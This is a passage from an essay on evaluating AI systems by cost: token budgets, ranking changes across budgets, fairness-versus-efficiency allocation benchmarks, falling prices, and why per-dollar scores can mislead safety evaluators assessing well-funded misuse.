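*The Organization of Inference*, the source of the earlier formula for dividing computation between planning and execution, also reports an experiment on 40 software repair tasks. Two AI models tried each task three times under each condition, with a limit of either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. In one condition, the model started work immediately. In another, it had to plan first and received the problem description only when it began the repair.

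Models that started immediately succeeded 59.6% of the time with either token limit. They used only about 6,300 tokens on average, so the higher limit made no difference. Models that planned first succeeded 36.2% of the time with the lower limit and 51.2% with the higher one, so doubling the limit reduced their disadvantage from 23.3 percentage points to 8.3. They ran out of tokens in 46.2% of attempts with the lower limit but in only 0.8% with the higher one. The paper recommends reporting the token limit and the number of tokens used alongside the results, so that readers can tell a bad method from one that ran out of tokens.

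In a separate experiment, planners that could see the problem succeeded less often than models that started immediately when the limit was 12,000 tokens (45.6% vs. 55.4%), but more often when it was 24,000 (82.5% vs. 52.9%). The disadvantage at the lower limit could be due to chance, but the advantage at the higher limit is too large for that. The researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence, because one missing result out of 1,200 broke a rule they had set in advance.

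Any single ratio of performance to spending is misleading when two systems change rank as the budget grows. Suppose, with invented formulas, that system A solves 50*b*/(*b* + 1) per cent of tasks when it can spend *b* dollars on each, and system B solves 90*b*/(*b* + 9) per cent. System A solves more tasks until the budget reaches $9 per task, after which system B does.

| Budget per task | A solves | B solves | A's points per dollar | B's points per dollar |
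|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| $3 | 37.5% | 22.5% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| $9 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $27 | 48.2% | 67.5% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| $81 | 49.4% | 81.0% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A is better than B on budgets below $9 and worse on larger ones. If A's developer tests it at $1 and B's developer tests it at $27, A scores ten times as many points per dollar, although B solves far more tasks. Testing both with the same budget would be fairer, but then dividing their scores by the budget can't change which is ahead.

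Averaging over budgets doesn't settle the ranking either. B leads by 45.0% to 41.0% over all five rows, but A leads by 38.9% to 36.0% if the tester leaves out the last row. Publishing the whole curve is better, because a buyer with $3 per task and a buyer with $27 can then each find the system that suits them. Researchers also need these curves to test allocation, because nobody can find the best way to divide a budget without knowing what each amount would achieve.

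### Separating skill from values

If a test asks two systems to distribute something both productively and fairly, their results can differ because one is more skilful or because they weigh the two goals differently. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of test to address this.

Their benchmark problems each have a best answer. In one, a model has a budget for office equipment and has to support as many workers as possible, who need equipment from every category. With two categories, the number of workers supported is the square root of the product of the two amounts. Five units of each therefore support five workers, eight and two support four, and ten and none support nobody. The model isn't told how effective each product is, but has 100 rounds to propose plans and receives the result of each. Its score is the number of workers its best plan supports, as a share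 of the maximum possible.

Fish and colleagues tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and none came close to full marks on the medium or hard versions of their benchmarks. Since the models had to learn how effective each product was, a low score could come from poor estimates or from poor allocation. Telling the models each product's effectiveness in half the runs would help separate these causes.

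The researchers use "litmus tests" for choices with no right answer. In one, a model assigns tasks to workers and has to balance the total value produced against how evenly it is distributed. GPT-4o gave more weight to equality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Both models were effective when asked to pursue only one of the goals, which makes it much more likely that the difference came from their priorities and not from their skill.

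*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how 20 models distribute work among 12 smaller AI models. The work represents jobs in a human community, so a recipient that gets more tasks is better off. Some recipients are more capable than others, so sharing the work equally reduces what the group achieves. Efficiency is the number of successes divided by their cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one recipient gets everything. The overall score is fairness times efficiency, averaged over 63 cases. The table compares the highest- and lowest-scoring models with three simple rules.

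| Who chooses the recipient | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: anyone at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The first two rules beat all 20 models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put group productivity ahead of equality, but I doubt the results show this. No model's efficiency exceeded 70, while a simple rule reached 122, so any models that valued efficiency were not very good at achieving it. GPT-5-High's distribution was far less equal than the fairest rule's and only slightly more efficient, which could be due to a lack of skill. The models were also at a disadvantage because they could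 see only the last three rounds, while the efficiency rule used each recipient's returns from all previous rounds.

The overall score also favours particular values. Because it multiplies the two measures, a 10% rise in fairness offsets a 9% fall in efficiency, and a model that maximises only output loses marks however skilfully it does so. The check in *EconEvals* would help. A researcher could ask each model to maximise efficiency alone, then equality alone, and interpret its compromise between them only if it did well at both.

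A model's compromise between fairness and efficiency can also change with its budget and instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Promising rewards for equal distributions raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and reduced efficiency by 7.28. To predict how a model will distribute scarce goods, evaluators should therefore test it with the budget and instructions it will have in use.

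### Falling prices

Scores per dollar quickly go out of date. Erol and colleagues fitted a curve to the lowest available cost of solving mathematics problems between May 2024 and February 2025. The part of the cost that was falling halved every 2.6 months for MATH-500, a set of competition questions, and every 7.1 months for AIME. If those rates lasted a year, that part would shrink by a factor of more than 24 for MATH-500 and about 3 for AIME.

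Because prices change, evaluators should publish quantities and prices separately. If a system uses two million tokens at $5 per million, the task costs $10. If the price later falls to $1 per million, the same work costs $2, and anyone who knows the number of tokens can update the figure. Tokens from different models involve different amounts of computation, so evaluators should also publish chip time or energy.

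Falling prices are also less of a problem for a measure of allocation. If every price halves and the budget halves too, the system can buy what it could before, and the gap between how it divides the budget and the best division stays the same. If only web searches become cheaper, the best division changes, and a good allocator should adjust its spending. The objection therefore applies to dividing results by cost, which the allocation account doesn't require.

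### Cheap systems that do little

Dividing by cost can also reward systems that are nearly useless. Erol and colleagues showed this by telling Llama-3.1-8B to answer difficult multiple-choice science questions at random. By their measure, a correct answer cost $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best model not told to guess. Most of the $8.07 was probably the price of a human expert for questions the model never answered correctly. Random guessing never required an expert, because it had some chance of being right on every question.

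One remedy they suggest is charging for mistakes. Suppose a guess costs $0.0001 and is right a quarter of the time, while a competent model charges $0.10 and is right nine times out of ten. A correct answer costs $0.0004 from the guesser and $0.11 from the model. But the guesser gives three wrong answers for every right one, while the model gives one for every nine right ones. If each wrong answer does more than about four cents of harm, the competent model is cheaper.

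Another remedy is a fixed budget, which Schaul and colleagues preferred for game-playing agents. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The winning system in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) solved 24% of the private puzzles for $0.20 each. The cheap program solves over 3,000 times as many puzzles per dollar but would still lose a contest with a fixed budget.

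Case and Danger used a program that needed less than five minutes of the time the competition allowed, and ran the previous year's winner in the time left. Together the two systems scored 31.53%. The saved time was valuable because another system could use it, as the idea of opportunity cost implies.

### What a well-funded user can obtain

People who judge whether an AI system is dangerous need to know what it can do for someone with plenty of money, and an efficiency score can hide this. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but very little for a government.

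Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in every 1,000 attempts, each attempt costs $100, and the user can recognise success.

| Spending | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| $10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| $300,000 | 3,000 | 95% |

An evaluator who spends $1,000 will almost certainly see no successes. The cost-of-pass formula then gives an infinite cost, which makes the task look impossible. Spending limits can mislead in the same way. According to a note on the ARC Prize leaderboard, it includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude all the GPT-6 Astra results in the earlier table, though ARC Prize published them.

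A defender of the allocation account can reply that the whole curve shows what a ratio leaves out. Safety evaluators can look at the largest budget a dangerous user might have, while a buyer looks at a smaller one. Cost still matters for safety because it affects how many people could use the system to do harm. If the price of an attack halved every year, an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost $12,500 in three years.

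This reply is right about the curve, but it still treats the results at the largest budgets as the most important. A wasteful system that succeeds with $300,000 does the same damage as an economical one that succeeds with $3,000, so the goal-achievement account is the better guide to the worst a system could do. Evaluators can rarely afford to test every task at the largest budget, so they have to estimate some results from cheaper tests. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget they tried, they should assume someone with more money could achieve more.
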